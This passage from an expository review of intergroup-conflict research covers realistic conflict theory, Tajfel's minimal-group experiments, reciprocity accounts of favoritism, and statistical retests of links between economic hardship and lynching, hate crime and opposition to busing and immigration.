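Campbell and the anthropologist Robert LeVine developed the theory further in their 1972 book *Ethnocentrism*. Its main propositions form a chain:

1. When the interests of two groups really conflict, the groups come into conflict.
2. The clash of interests, together with any past fighting, leads the members of each group to see the other as a threat.
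3. The threat makes them hostile toward the group it comes from.
4. It makes them more loyal to one another.
5. It tightens the boundary around the group, so that it matters more who belongs.
6. It makes members less likely to defect, and harsher toward those who do.

Tajfel and Turner call the opening proposition "deceptively simple" in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. It links two different things, a conflict of interest over who can have what and the conflict people engage in, so it is not a tautology, though it can sound like one.

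The theory differs most clearly from its rivals in claiming that hostility is directed at the source of the threat. If people hated outsiders because they were frustrated, almost any outsider could be the target. Brewer cites a 1998 study by Duckitt and Mphuthing in which Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, the people most associated with apartheid, but not of English-speaking whites or of whites in general. That is the pattern one would expect if the hostility came from a particular conflict.

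The boys at Robbers Cave had already shown some of the behavior that the later propositions describe. The Rattlers talked of putting up signs on the ball diamond and other places they considered theirs. Craig, the Eagles' first leader, walked away from the rope before the first tug-of-war was over and pretended to be asleep during a raid. "He's quit us again," the others said after he left another contest, and by the end of the tournament he had fallen to fifth in the group. Some of that fall was probably due to Mason, who was a better athlete. The Eagles did not punish every deserter. Bryan was so afraid of fighting that he sometimes hid in the bushes, but only Mason penalized him for it, which Sherif and colleagues attributed to how many of the Eagles were frightened themselves.

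### Evidence from East Africa

LeVine and Campbell wanted evidence from outside summer camps, so they had anthropologists record a people's traditional attitudes toward about fifteen other groups, near and far. In *Ethnocentrism and Intergroup Relations*, LeVine and Campbell (1970) worked out from each theory which groups should be most hostile, which outsiders they should dislike most, and what stereotypes they should hold. The natural predictions of realistic conflict theory are that the most threatened groups will be the most hostile and will most dislike their most direct competitors, usually their neighbors.

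The results were mixed at best. If threat produces both loyalty and hostility, groups that think highly of themselves should also keep outsiders at a greater distance. Brewer reports that when she and Campbell compared 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all of them rated themselves above every outgroup on qualities such as honesty, friendliness and trustworthiness, but the correlation between a group's self-regard and its distance from outsiders was essentially zero. Neither measure exactly matches what the theory describes, since a people can avoid its neighbors without hating them. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with Sumner's idea that love of insiders and hatred of outsiders have a common source. Brewer suggests that the two may go together only where groups are competing, or think they are.

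LeVine and Campbell also reanalyzed a 1961 survey in which a hundred people in each of twelve tribal areas of Kenya said which other groups they found friendly or unfriendly, which they would most or least like to live among, and which would cause the most or least trouble for security after independence. They scored each group by subtracting the percentage of unfavorable mentions from the percentage of favorable ones. Groups with a similar language and a belief in common origin averaged +23, those of intermediate similarity −1, and dissimilar groups −10. Once they took similarity into account, living close together made no clear difference to the scores.

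This is hard for a simple version of the theory to explain, because neighbors are the most likely rivals for land and water. But most of the exceptions to the pattern came from party politics. The Kikuyu and the Luo, the two largest groups, were allies despite having little in common, and several smaller groups had formed a party because they feared that those two would dominate them. Domination is the kind of threat Campbell had in mind. So culture seems to have accounted for much of who liked whom, but political interests could override it.

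### How real must the conflict be?

Campbell also proposed that a false belief that an outgroup is a threat produces solidarity and hostility. This is plausible, and it fits the Eagles, who became convinced after a visit by the Rattlers that things in their hideout had changed when nothing had. But it makes the theory much harder to refute, and impossible to refute if its defenders infer what groups believed from whether they were hostile. If two villages quarrel in a wet year, when the well is full, a defender can say they must have thought water was short. If they stay on good terms through a drought, the defender can say that perhaps they hadn't noticed it.

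Wealth, power and prestige are scarce, so according to realistic conflict theory, groups that have little of them should resent groups that have a lot. Yet Tajfel and Turner noted that decades of research had found that Black Americans, French Canadians and New Zealand Maoris, among others, often belittled their own group and admired the dominant one. One could reply that only perceived conflicts create hostility, and that these groups do not perceive one because people mostly compare themselves with others like themselves. Tajfel and Turner granted that this might help to explain why unequal societies are stable. They did not think it could explain why the same groups had suddenly become proud and militant, often when they were less deprived than before. They thought a search for a better group identity had helped to revive the groups' claims to resources.

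That is a serious but not decisive objection to the idea that real conflict drives perceived threat. People also press a claim when they start to think they can win it, and a group whose position has just improved somewhat has more reason to expect to win.

Testing the theory requires measuring what people believe about the competition separately from how they feel about the other group. Lolliot (2024), in *Realistic Group Conflict Theory*, describes a 1998 survey in which native Dutch shopkeepers guessed that immigrants owned about 40 percent of the businesses in their area, when the true figure was 13 percent. Lolliot concludes that the immigrants posed no actual threat and that perceiving one was enough to cause prejudice. That goes too far, because 13 percent of the shops is still some competition, and shopkeepers who already disliked immigrants may well have overestimated their share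 as a result.

An experimenter can avoid the second problem by telling two sets of strangers different things about the same contest, so that only one set thinks somebody has to lose. The theory would be in doubt if the groups in that set were no more hostile than the others, or if groups who knew they were competing and cared about the result stayed on good terms.

The theory can be called "realistic" only if perceptions also follow the facts at least loosely. Van der Dennen gives a speculative evolutionary reason to think that the link is loose. For our ancestors, ignoring one dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one did little damage, so natural selection may have favored people who saw too many threats. But if imaginary rivals were as common as real ones, it would be hard to tell Campbell's theory from the older idea that unhappy people invent their enemies.

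### Girls' clubs, managers and a camp in Lebanon

Other researchers were checking whether Sherif's results held for people other than American boys. Avigdor's 1951 dissertation, which predates Robbers Cave, compared the stereotypes formed by girls' clubs that worked together with those formed by clubs that came into conflict. The clubs in conflict came to describe each other unfavorably. This is evidence of what the girls thought of one another, not of hostile acts like the flag burning at Robbers Cave.

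The American psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton worked with adults, mostly managers on training courses. Small groups met until they had settled down, and then each wrote a solution to the same problem, knowing that somebody would pick the best one. The winners received no prizes like the knives and medals at Robbers Cave. People overrated their own group's solution and thought they understood the rival one better than they did. When representatives of the groups met to choose a winner, they nearly always backed their own group's solution. In some cases the hostility became so intense that Blake and Mouton had to stop the experiment.

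Overrating one's own work is only ingroup favoritism. The representatives' loyalty fits the proposition about defectors, because a delegate who conceded that the other solution was better had to explain this to the group. Tajfel and Turner observe that the fiercer a conflict of interests is, the more people despise a "renegade." Only the contests that Blake and Mouton broke off seem to have produced enmity. Blake and Mouton also studied a dispute between a company's management and its union, where more than pride was at stake. McKenzie and Twose report in *Applications and Extensions of Realistic Conflict Theory* that Blake and Mouton concluded the two sides should replace win-lose bargaining with joint problem solving.

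Lutfy Diab published a repetition of the camp experiment in 1970. He brought eighteen boys from Beirut to a camp and divided them into two teams, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, each with five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the teams rather than between the religious groups. McKenzie and Twose report that Diab had to abandon the study because the hostility had become dangerous.

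Each of Diab's teams mixed Christians and Muslims. A Christian boy had four Christian teammates and five Christian opponents, so if he had put his religion first, he would have had more friends on the other team than on his own. It is striking that a new team could count for more than religion in a country that had a civil war five years later, partly along religious lines. But Diab's contests never set Christians against Muslims, so the camp showed only that religion did not decide the sides when the prizes went to teams. If the prizes had gone to the winning religion, the boys might well have fought along religious lines.

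The Robbers Cave study had no comparison groups that did not compete. Stephen Worchel and his colleagues included such groups in a 1978 laboratory experiment. Some pairs of groups competed and others worked independently, and in some pairs the two groups wore different uniforms. According to McKenzie and Twose's summary, groups liked each other least when they had competed and also dressed differently. When the groups later cooperated, they came to like each other more, especially if they succeeded, dressed alike and had not competed before. Competition and visible differences between the groups therefore both contributed to dislike. However, dislike between groups of strangers in a laboratory is a mild form of hostility.

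### Scouts who already knew one another

In all of Sherif's camps, the boys began as strangers, unlike most real rivals. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) therefore tested his hypotheses, in *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments*, at a camp of English scouts who already knew one another well. The scouts competed, and some of them formed stereotypes of their opponents, but no outright hostility followed. Solidarity within the groups fell, though his hypotheses predicted it would rise.

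Solidarity may have fallen because the scouts already knew one another. Sherif's boys began as strangers, so their solidarity could only rise, whereas boys who have camped together for years may arrive about as loyal as they will ever be and then start to irritate one another. The lack of hostility is harder to reconcile with the theory. The scouts knew that they were competing, so a defender cannot say that they failed to perceive it, though perhaps they did not care enough about winning. Tyerman and Spencer found that groups differed in motivation and that their relations with other groups differed accordingly, and they substantially supported Sherif's ideas about how far boys become personally involved in their group. McKenzie and Twose nevertheless judge that the research as a whole has "convincingly validated" the theory's basic tenets. That is too generous to the strong claim that hostility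 appears whenever an outgroup blocks a group's goals.

Several things may have kept the peace among the scouts, most obviously that they already knew each other. Acquaintance alone is a poor explanation, because friendships did not prevent hostility at Sherif's 1949 camp, where staff deliberately separated new friends into different groups. But those friendships were only days old, and the scouts had known each other longer.

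The adults also differed. Sherif's staff timed meals so that one group would find the other's insults, and generally let quarrels run until somebody might get hurt, whereas a scout leader wants a quiet camp. Tyerman and Spencer found that individual boys responded to appeals for cooperation between the groups, as Sherif had expected, and somebody in an ordinary scout camp is likely to make such appeals early. Even at Robbers Cave, neither group ever attacked without its leader's approval, so the boy leading a group could have prevented a raid.

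The scouts also arrived with rules about how to treat a rival, including the Scout Law's principle that a scout is a brother to every other scout, whereas the Rattlers had spent their first week deciding that they were tough. Tyerman and Spencer's camp cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the scouts had all of them at once. Diab's camp suggests that having something in common is not enough to prevent hostility, since each boy there shared a religion with many boys on the other team. The scouts belonged to a troop that would keep meeting after camp, while the boys in Oklahoma had never met before camp and had much less reason to worry about seeing one another again.

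## Groups that favor their own without competing, from 1969

Tyerman and Spencer's scouts competed without becoming enemies, which counts against the claim that competition is enough to produce enmity. Testing whether enmity needs competition requires two groups with nothing to contest. Robbers Cave did not meet that condition. The Rattlers wanted to run strangers off a ball field before the tournament, but the park had only one good diamond, so there was already something to compete for. From the late 1960s, psychologists in Europe tried to remove everything that two groups might fight over, to see whether any bias remained.

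### Green and blue children

The psychologists Rabbie and Horwitz made one of the first attempts in 1969. According to Brown's *Prejudice* (2011), they randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren who had never met into groups of four, called the groups "green" and "blue," and said the division was for administrative reasons. The children worked alone for a few minutes on irrelevant tasks. Some then heard that resources were short, so only one group would get new transistor radios as a reward for helping, and a coin toss would decide which. The control group heard nothing about radios. Then all the children rated one another.

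The children in the coin-toss condition rated members of their own group more favorably than members of the other group. The control children did not seem to, and Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label alone was not enough to bias anyone. When they enlarged the control group, they found a statistically significant bias there too, and in 1982 they conceded that their conclusion had been premature.

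Even the first result did not come from competition in the usual sense. The radios were scarce and only one group could have them, but neither group could do anything to win them, so a child who missed out had no reason to blame the other group.

### Paying for a lead

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, went further. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) wanted a situation where neither self-interest nor earlier hostility could explain why people discriminated. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the participants in the 1970 experiments were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one Bristol school, who already knew each other to some extent. Some estimated the number of dots on a screen, and others chose between abstract paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenter then told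 each boy privately which group his answers had put him in, although the assignment was random. No boy knew who else was in his group.

These were minimal groups, which have no contact, history or conflict of interest. Each boy then filled in a booklet, dividing money between pairs of other boys whom he knew only by code number and group name. He could never give money to himself.

Each page showed a row of boxes, and he had to pick one. On a page that Brown reproduces, a boy in the Klee group would get 25 points in the first box and a boy in the Kandinsky group 19. Each step to the right took two points from the Klee boy and one from the Kandinsky boy. Six of the thirteen boxes show the pattern:

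| Box | Klee boy gets | Kandinsky boy gets | Total | Kandinsky boy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25 | 19 | 44 | −6 |
| 4th | 19 | 16 | 35 | −3 |
| 7th | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 8th | 11 | 12 | 23 | +1 |
| 10th | 7 | 10 | 17 | +3 |
| 13th | 1 | 7 | 8 | +6 |

Suppose a boy in the Kandinsky group is filling in this page. If he wants his groupmate to have as much money as possible, he picks the first box, which also takes the most from the experimenters. If he wants equality, he picks the seventh. If he wants the largest possible lead, he picks the last, and his groupmate gets 7 points instead of 19. On average, the Kandinsky boys chose between the seventh and eighth boxes. Their groupmates got six or seven points fewer than they could have had, but slightly more than the Klee boys got.

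Brown calls this a strategy of maximizing the difference, which is a strong description of an average so close to the equal split. Moving from the first box to the seventh gives the groupmate six fewer points and only makes the two boys equal. The groupmate gets ahead only in the last fraction of a step. A class in which most boys wanted to be fair and a few wanted to win would produce the same average.

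The boys saw each page at least twice, the second time with the group names reversed. When the names were reversed, the first box gave the groupmate 25 points and the other boy 19, so it offered the largest total, the most points for the boy's own group and the largest lead over the other group. A boy who cared only about equality would pick the seventh box both times. The experimenters compared the two answers to separate fairness from favoritism, and they found both. On another page, the points in every box added up to 23, and more than 70 percent of the boys favored their own group. The average choice gave a groupmate 13 or 14 points and the other boy 9 or 10.

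Tajfel and Turner report that boys gave less in total to two recipients from the other group than to two from their own. The boys' own group gained nothing from this, and neither loyalty alone nor fairness can explain it.

The boys may have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology portrays human nature, objects that the design removes the usual grounds for dividing money, such as merit, need and past dealings, so that people who know they are in an experiment have only a label to go on. Tajfel and Turner had already replied to part of this. Interviews after the sessions showed that the participants did not share an idea of how they ought to behave, and that the tiny minority who guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. Tajfel also asked why a hint about groups should make boys discriminate rather than, say,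 cooperate to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. The reply is good, but it doesn't show that people would rely on a trivial label if they knew anything else about each other.

### Winning by comparison

Tajfel and his colleague John Turner explained the results with what became known as social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and their self-image depends partly on the groups they belong to. They can judge a group only by comparing it with others. A boy who has just learned that he belongs to the Kandinsky group therefore wants it to come out ahead of the Klee group, and the experimenter lets him compare the two only by the money they receive. He would rather his group get less money and beat the other group than get more and fall behind it.

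If that is right, people should be more biased against a group they compare themselves with. Turner and Rupert Brown tested this with children, who divided payments between their own group and another. The children discriminated more when the other group's performance was relevant to judging their own. People should also look for new ways to win when they can't win in the old ones. In a 1966 study by Gérard Lemaine, groups of children built huts, and the groups with poorer materials tended to draw attention to other things they had built around the hut.

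Hornsey (2008) finds it paradoxical that a theory about the influence of social context grew out of an experiment with hardly any context. Tajfel and Turner wrote that they meant their theory "not to replace" Sherif's but to supplement it. They accepted that opposed interests cause conflict, and added a second kind of competition. Groups in realistic competition want something that has value in itself, while groups in social competition want to be better than the other group, and the prize may otherwise be worthless. Their example of social competition was a group of workers who don't particularly want higher pay but act to stop another group from catching up. They admitted that the example isn't purely social competition, because a pay differential usually brings other advantages.

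Losers of a realistic contest should resent the winners for taking something from them, but losers of a contest over status may accept that the other side is better if they think the rules were fair. Several experimenters had found losing groups that raised their opinion of the winners. Such acceptance might help explain how the English scouts stayed on decent terms, though nobody asked them whether they thought their contests were fair.

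Tajfel and Turner also wrote that research at Bristol suggested a difference between rating another group below one's own and being hostile to it. They expected open hostility when one group blocks another's attempt to stand out, but acknowledged that this prediction still needed testing.

### Expecting the favor back

The main rival explanation, associated with the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, is that people favor their group because they expect its members to do the same for them. Psychologists call this bounded generalized reciprocity, "generalized" because the person who returns the favor need not be the one who received it. In Tajfel's booklets, a Kandinsky boy couldn't repay any particular boy, since he knew the others only by code number. But his own earnings depended on what the others gave him, so if he assumed that Kandinsky boys favored each other, he had a reason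 to favor them too.

In 1993 Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka separated the two explanations by telling some participants that they would receive a fixed sum from the experimenter, so that no one else's choices could affect the amount. These participants could take as much pride in their group as before, but the favoritism disappeared. In more recent experiments with children and adults, whose conclusions the blog Ethical Psychology reposted, changing whether participants expected to collaborate with their group could also eliminate the bias. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that identifying with a group probably results from cooperating with its members, rather than causing that cooperation.

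If people cooperate because they expect favors in return, group boundaries should matter less than the chance of meeting again. *Unbounded indirect reciprocity (2017)* proposes that people will also cooperate with outsiders to protect their reputation, provided they expect to deal with those outsiders later. People from two villages that share a weekly market would then have a reason to treat each other well, even if they see themselves as separate groups.

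However, neither explanation fits easily with some experiments by the psychologists Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey that used no groups. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) reports that more than 1,400 people in Britain chose between paintings, estimated numbers of dots or tossed a coin. They then gave money to one other person, knowing only that person's answer or coin toss. On average they gave 43.1 percent more to someone whose result matched their own, and the coin toss alone was enough to produce a bias.

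Two people who both threw heads may have become a group of sorts, as a defender of social identity theory can argue, but the defender would then have to explain what *doesn't* make a group. Billig and Tajfel had also found in 1973 that people discriminated more when they were openly given group labels at random than when they had similar tastes but no labels, so the label probably adds something to mere likeness. The evidence for expected reciprocity seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that a wish for superiority explains most of the bias, but several causes may well contribute.

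### Helping one's own without harming others

Brewer argues that this favoritism, whatever explains it, differs from hostility. People survive by sharing food, information and help, but someone who helps everybody will soon meet people who take and never give. Limiting help to a group whose members recognize a duty to each other reduces that risk. On this view, a group's boundary marks whom its members can trust. Members need not wish outsiders ill, and may regard them with indifference, sympathy or even admiration. One informant in Brewer's cross-cultural study of ethnocentrism said, "we have our ways and they have their ways."

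Brewer's experimental evidence is a 1992 finding by Amélie Mummendey and colleagues that the bias almost disappears when people distribute burdens instead of money. People seemed willing to give outsiders less, but reluctant to hurt them. The evidence is mixed, however. Tajfel and colleagues had reported favoritism in both rewards and penalties, and Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas note in *Minimal Group Effect* that only a few later studies confirm the difference, while others find none.

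Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a more direct test in 2008. Two groups of three people play, and each player starts with ten tokens. A player can keep a token, put it in a pool that helps the player's own group, or put it in a second pool that helps the group equally and also takes money from the other side. One token has these effects, in units of money:

| Use of one token | The player | Each of two groupmates | Each of three outsiders |
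|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to the helping pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Give it to the harming pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Giving a token to either pool leaves the player one unit worse off than keeping it, but leaves the player's group of three one unit better off in total. Each player ends with 20 units if all six keep everything, 30 if all six give everything to the helping pool, and nothing if all six give everything to the harming pool, because the gains and losses cancel. Both pools have the same effect on the player and their group, so the only reason to choose the harming pool is to make the other group worse off.

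Players contributed almost exclusively to the helping pool. When groupmates could talk before playing, they gave more to that pool but no more to the harming one. They passed up a bigger lead that would have cost them nothing extra. Tajfel's boys had given up points for a small lead, but they did it by making a gift smaller, which is easier on the conscience than taking money somebody already has.

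Real rivals treat each other somewhat worse than strangers in a laboratory do. Weisel, in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, describes experiments that Weisel and Böhm published in 2015 with fans of football clubs and supporters of political parties. Many players withheld help from the other side when they could show hostility that way, especially where the enmity was strong. They were generally reluctant to harm the other side actively, except when they objected to it on moral grounds. This exception is some evidence against the claim that hostility requires competition, because moral disgust can cause hostility between groups that do not want the same goods. The evidence is limited, though, because political parties also compete for power.

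In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues gave people the further option of helping both groups. In three experiments, people preferred to help only their own group, but less so when this hurt the other one. In *Ingroup Love Drives Ingroup Bias Within Natural Groups*, Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch studied groups in Ethiopia, some on neutral terms and some enemies, and found that the bias took the form of concern for one's own members.

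Favoritism can still do harm. Brewer points out that people are less likely to help outsiders in ambiguous situations or to give them the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders can lose jobs or flats as a result, even if nobody dislikes them.

### What competition adds

Researchers have found the bias in many places, though it varies a good deal. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which covered more than four decades of minimal-group studies. Discrimination rose when participants believed they had chosen their group or shared a common fate with it, as the Dutch children did over the radios. It also rose when experimenters first prompted participants to think about loyalty or competition, and fell when they stressed equality. Most participants were white, middle-class university students in rich countries.

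Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, studied 1,850 people. Each participant repeatedly chose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another person gained a lot. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times higher for someone in the participant's own group. For example, a person who would be generous to one outsider in five would be generous to slightly more than half of insiders. The bias appeared in every country. But the groups weren't strictly minimal, because the researchers tried to make them matter more by first having participants compete against a member of the other group for a bonus. Competition may therefore explain part of the large effect.

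Studies of children come closer to separating the two. In *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited*, children with two toys to hand out to two puppets nearly always gave one to each, whether or not one puppet belonged to their own group. Children in an earlier study also divided things fairly when there were enough for everyone, but favored their own side when there were two items for four recipients. Scarcity could change how the children shared just by making an equal division impossible, without creating hostility.

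Brewer points out that when one side's gain is the other's loss, any preference for insiders comes at the expense of outsiders, even if nobody bears them ill will. This is probably the simplest thing competition adds to favoritism. If an elder in the upper village always lets his own people draw water first, the lower village waits ten minutes in a wet year and goes without in a drought, although the elder feels the same in both years. The lower villagers can't see his motives, however, and may easily conclude that he hates them.

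Competition may also change whom people fight, and their rivals are often compatriots. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalyzes data on 18,411 people in 42 societies and finds that 48 percent cooperated more with their compatriots than with foreigners and strangers, while 32 percent did the reverse. Across countries, favoritism in cooperation was essentially unrelated to how people treated their own group in contests.

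Hostility alone does not determine who attacks. *Spoils Division Rules Shape Aggression Between Natural Groups* describes a contest among three Ethiopian societies, some at peace with one another and some not. When the winners shared the spoils equally, people put more into the contest if their group was on hostile terms with the other. When a privileged few were due a larger share, those few played to attack and the rest played to defend. The prospect of a larger share also made people fight harder, and it can lead people to harm others for gain without hating them.

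## Economic hardship and ethnic hostility, retested from 1998

Researchers can't randomly assign scarcity outside a laboratory, so they have checked whether people treated other groups worse after prices fell or jobs disappeared. For decades, the best-known evidence that they do came from data on cotton and lynching in the American South.

### Cotton prices and lynchings

In *Minor Studies of Aggression*, the Yale psychologists Hovland and Sears (1940) tested the frustration theory, which Sears had helped to propose the year before. The theory was that people become more aggressive the more something interferes with their goals. Bad business conditions interfere with most of what people do to earn a living, so Hovland and Sears expected aggressive acts to be more common in depressions than in good years. They tested this with lynchings, for which yearly counts existed, and found that from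 1882 to 1930 lynchings rose when the economy did badly.

They still had to explain why white Southerners in a bad year would kill Black people, who had not set the price of cotton. They argued that a ruined farmer could not attack a price. He might blame the merchant or the landlord, but these men had protection, and attacking them would bring punishment. In their account, he therefore turned on people who could not retaliate.

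Realistic conflict theory instead explains the choice of victim by competition between Black and white workers for the same jobs. The economist Christian (2014) argues in *Lynchings, Labour, and Cotton in the US South* that when cotton prices were low and employers needed fewer workers, white workers used lynching to scare Black competitors away. If so, lynching was partly a means to an economic end, although many lynchings were far crueler than was needed to frighten competitors. Even a perfect correlation between cotton prices and lynchings would fit both explanations, so it could not show which is correct.

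Scholars quickly accepted the correlation. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of American race relations, treated it as demonstrated. Two years later, Mintz objected that lynchings had been declining for decades, so anything else with a long trend over the same years would correlate with them even if it had no influence on them. When he removed the trend, the relationship became much weaker.

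Hepworth and West returned to the question in 1988 with better statistics. They removed from each series whatever its trend and past values could predict, then tested whether the economy did unexpectedly badly in the same years that mobs killed unexpectedly many people. This method suits the frustration theory, because people have less reason to feel thwarted by a bad year if they never expected a good one. They found no reliable relationship between the killings and cotton prices, but a sizable one between the killings and the Ayres index, an early measure of the national economy.

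Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, reproduced that result and then changed one choice at a time. Hepworth and West had used logarithms, which measure proportional change. Mobs killed 102 Black people in 1898, 51 in 1922 and 17 in 1925. The fall from 102 to 51 is larger in lives, but the fall from 51 to 17 is larger in logarithms, because it is a fall of two thirds rather than a half. Logarithms therefore give the 1920s, when lynchings were fewer, a great deal of influence. Green and colleagues also tried different years, and replaced the Ayres index with growth in national output per person. A correlation of −1 would mean that lynchings rose in perfect step with economic decline, and 0 would mean no relationship:

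| Measure of lynching, with trend removed | Years | Correlation with the Ayres index | Correlation with growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of victims | 1882–1930 | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Number of victims | 1882–1930 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Logarithm of victims | 1882–1920 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Number of victims | 1882–1920 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Logarithm of victims | 1882–1938 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
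| Number of victims | 1882–1938 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

Only the correlation that Hepworth and West reported is large. The longer series matters most, because Hovland and Sears stopped just before the Great Depression, the obvious test of their theory. Between 1930 and 1931, output per person fell by 8.5 percent, and the number of Black people lynched fell from 20 to 12. The next year, output fell by another 15.4 percent, and the number lynched fell to 6.

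This is strong evidence against the claim that national hardship drives lynching, but does not show that cotton never mattered. By 1930 lynching had been declining for a generation, and the Depression might have slowed that decline without reversing it. National totals can also differ from what happened in particular counties. Tolnay and Beck (1995), in *A Festival of Violence*, studied ten southern states and found that lynchings became more frequent when cotton prices fell. Green and colleagues objected that small changes to the statistical model removed this result too.

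Rainfall offers a better test because it varies between counties for reasons unrelated to race relations. Economists have found that in the early twentieth century, heavy rain in May reduced a community's cotton yield and made a lynching there more likely the following year. So a local link between cotton and lynching probably existed. But a ruined crop both frustrates farmers and leaves less cotton to pick, so this finding doesn't show whether mobs attacked scapegoats or competitors.

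### Unemployment and hate crime in New York

Green and colleagues also ran a new test using records from the New York City police unit that investigated crimes motivated by the victim's race, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They counted the attacks each month on Black people, white people, Jews, Asians, and gay men and lesbians in four boroughs from 1987 to 1995. Unemployment rose from 4.3 percent in 1988 to 13 percent in 1992, then fell to 7 percent.

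The study compared unemployment with each kind of hate crime in the same month and in each of the next twelve months, for a total of 65 correlations. Four were statistically significant, and only two of those were in the predicted direction, at delays of five and seven months that no theory would predict. Chance alone would produce about three significant results out of 65.

Incomplete data could explain the result, since many victims never go to the police, but the records showed sensible patterns in other respects. Attacks on Black people and attacks on white people rose and fell together, as they would if each side retaliated. Hate crimes were also more common where minorities were moving into mostly white areas. This pattern fits Sherif's theory better than the unemployment figures do, because the residents may have thought of the neighborhood as theirs, as the Rattlers thought of the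 ball diamond. It could also mean that the residents simply disliked the newcomers.

The results count more heavily against the frustration theory than against Sherif's. Sherif's theory gives no reason to expect more attacks on gay men in a recession, since they are not a rival group in the labor market. Studies elsewhere have also mostly found little connection between hardship and hate crime. Green and colleagues cite weak links between unemployment and hate crime in 100 North Carolina counties, and none between economic conditions and racist crime across localities in Germany. In an exception, a 1995 study by Stenner, unemployment and inflation predicted white violence against Black Americans between 1960 and 1989, but Green and colleagues thought its statistics were crude. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime*, which compares American states between 2002 and 2008, reports what it calls weak evidence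 that hardship matters.

Green and colleagues suggest that the anger caused by hard times fades too soon to produce more hate crime. In one experiment, people who had seen aggressive material were at first more aggressive than others, but the difference had disappeared fifteen minutes later. Child abuse increases in downturns, perhaps because the victim is already nearby, whereas lynchings and hate crimes are usually committed by groups, which need time to gather and find someone to attack.

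Green and colleagues also suggest that somebody has to tell people whom to blame for hardship. Hovland and Sears reported in their 1940 article that American voters punished the party in power for dry weather. It stayed in office in seven of eight presidential elections that followed unusually wet terms and lost six of seven that followed dry ones. Later research in many countries has confirmed that voters punish governments for a bad economy. Opposition politicians encourage this throughout their campaigns, whereas the officials who defended lynching mostly accused Black people of immorality, not of taking jobs. Violence sometimes followed when labor leaders and others did warn white workers about Black competitors, as before the St. Louis riots of 1917. The idea is plausible, but Green and colleagues picked these examples after the fact and did not test it.

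### My job and our country

Surveys can measure whom people think they are competing with, which an unemployment rate does not. They can also distinguish a threat to a person's own livelihood from a threat to the person's group, two things that realistic conflict theory has often failed to separate.

Many white Americans in the 1970s said they believed in racial equality but opposed busing, which sent children to schools outside their neighborhoods to integrate the schools. The political psychologist David Sears (not the Sears of the lynching study) and his colleagues found that white people with a personal stake, such as a child in public school or a busing plan nearby, were not noticeably more opposed than others, but those who scored high on a scale of racial intolerance were. They concluded that opposition came from prejudice learned in childhood, not from any conflict of interest.

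Bobo (1983), in *Whites' Opposition to Busing*, reanalyzed the same national surveys, with 2,315 white respondents in 1972 and 1,962 in 1976. He agreed that personal exposure to busing generally had no direct effect, but he thought Sears should have looked at group interests instead of personal ones. He pointed out that Black voters opposed Ronald Reagan because they thought he was bad for Black people, though most of them faced no immediate personal loss. White people could likewise see busing as a loss for white people.

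Bobo found that the intolerance scale mixed several attitudes. Some of its questions were about Black people, such as whether they were less intelligent or whether white people could keep them out of a neighborhood. Others were about politics, such as whether civil rights leaders were pushing too fast. These attitudes did not predict opposition to busing about equally well, as they should have if they all came from one underlying prejudice. In 1972, opposition to busing had a correlation of 0.26 with the belief that civil rights leaders were pushing too fast and 0.12 with the belief that Black people were less intelligent. When Bobo put all the attitudes into one model, support for segregation did not significantly predict opposition to busing, but the "too fast" question and opposition to government action on civil rights did. In 1976, a general dislike of Black people did not predict opposition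 to busing either.

So it seems that people can oppose a policy because they think their group will lose by it, even if they personally will not. But two other questions Bobo chose to measure threat, on whether Black people's political actions were violent and whether those actions had hurt their own cause, did not predict opposition to busing. Dislike of the people who would benefit, rather than a sense of threat, can also lead someone to say that civil rights leaders are pushing too fast.

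Research on immigration has reached a similar result with far more data. *Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2014) reviewed about 100 studies from more than two dozen countries. If people judged immigration by its effect on their own wages, workers with little schooling should most oppose immigrants with little schooling, and engineers should most oppose foreign engineers. Early studies found that less skilled Americans were more opposed to immigration, but their surveys had not asked which immigrants people had in mind. A later experiment randomly assigned Americans to questions about either highly skilled or low-skilled immigrants, and those with more education were more favorable to both. A survey in 22 European countries showed the same pattern, even among people outside the labor force, who had no wages to protect.

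Self-interest does appear where competition is direct. American high-tech workers were 7 to 10 percentage points more opposed than other workers to granting more visas to foreign high-tech workers, but less than 5 percent of the labor force worked in that sector. Most people seemed to think about the country as a whole, especially its culture and, to a lesser extent, its economy. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2017) dispute part of this in *Self-interest, beliefs, and policy opinions*. They argue that what matters is how people believe immigration will affect them, so earlier work that compared people by skill underestimated self-interest.

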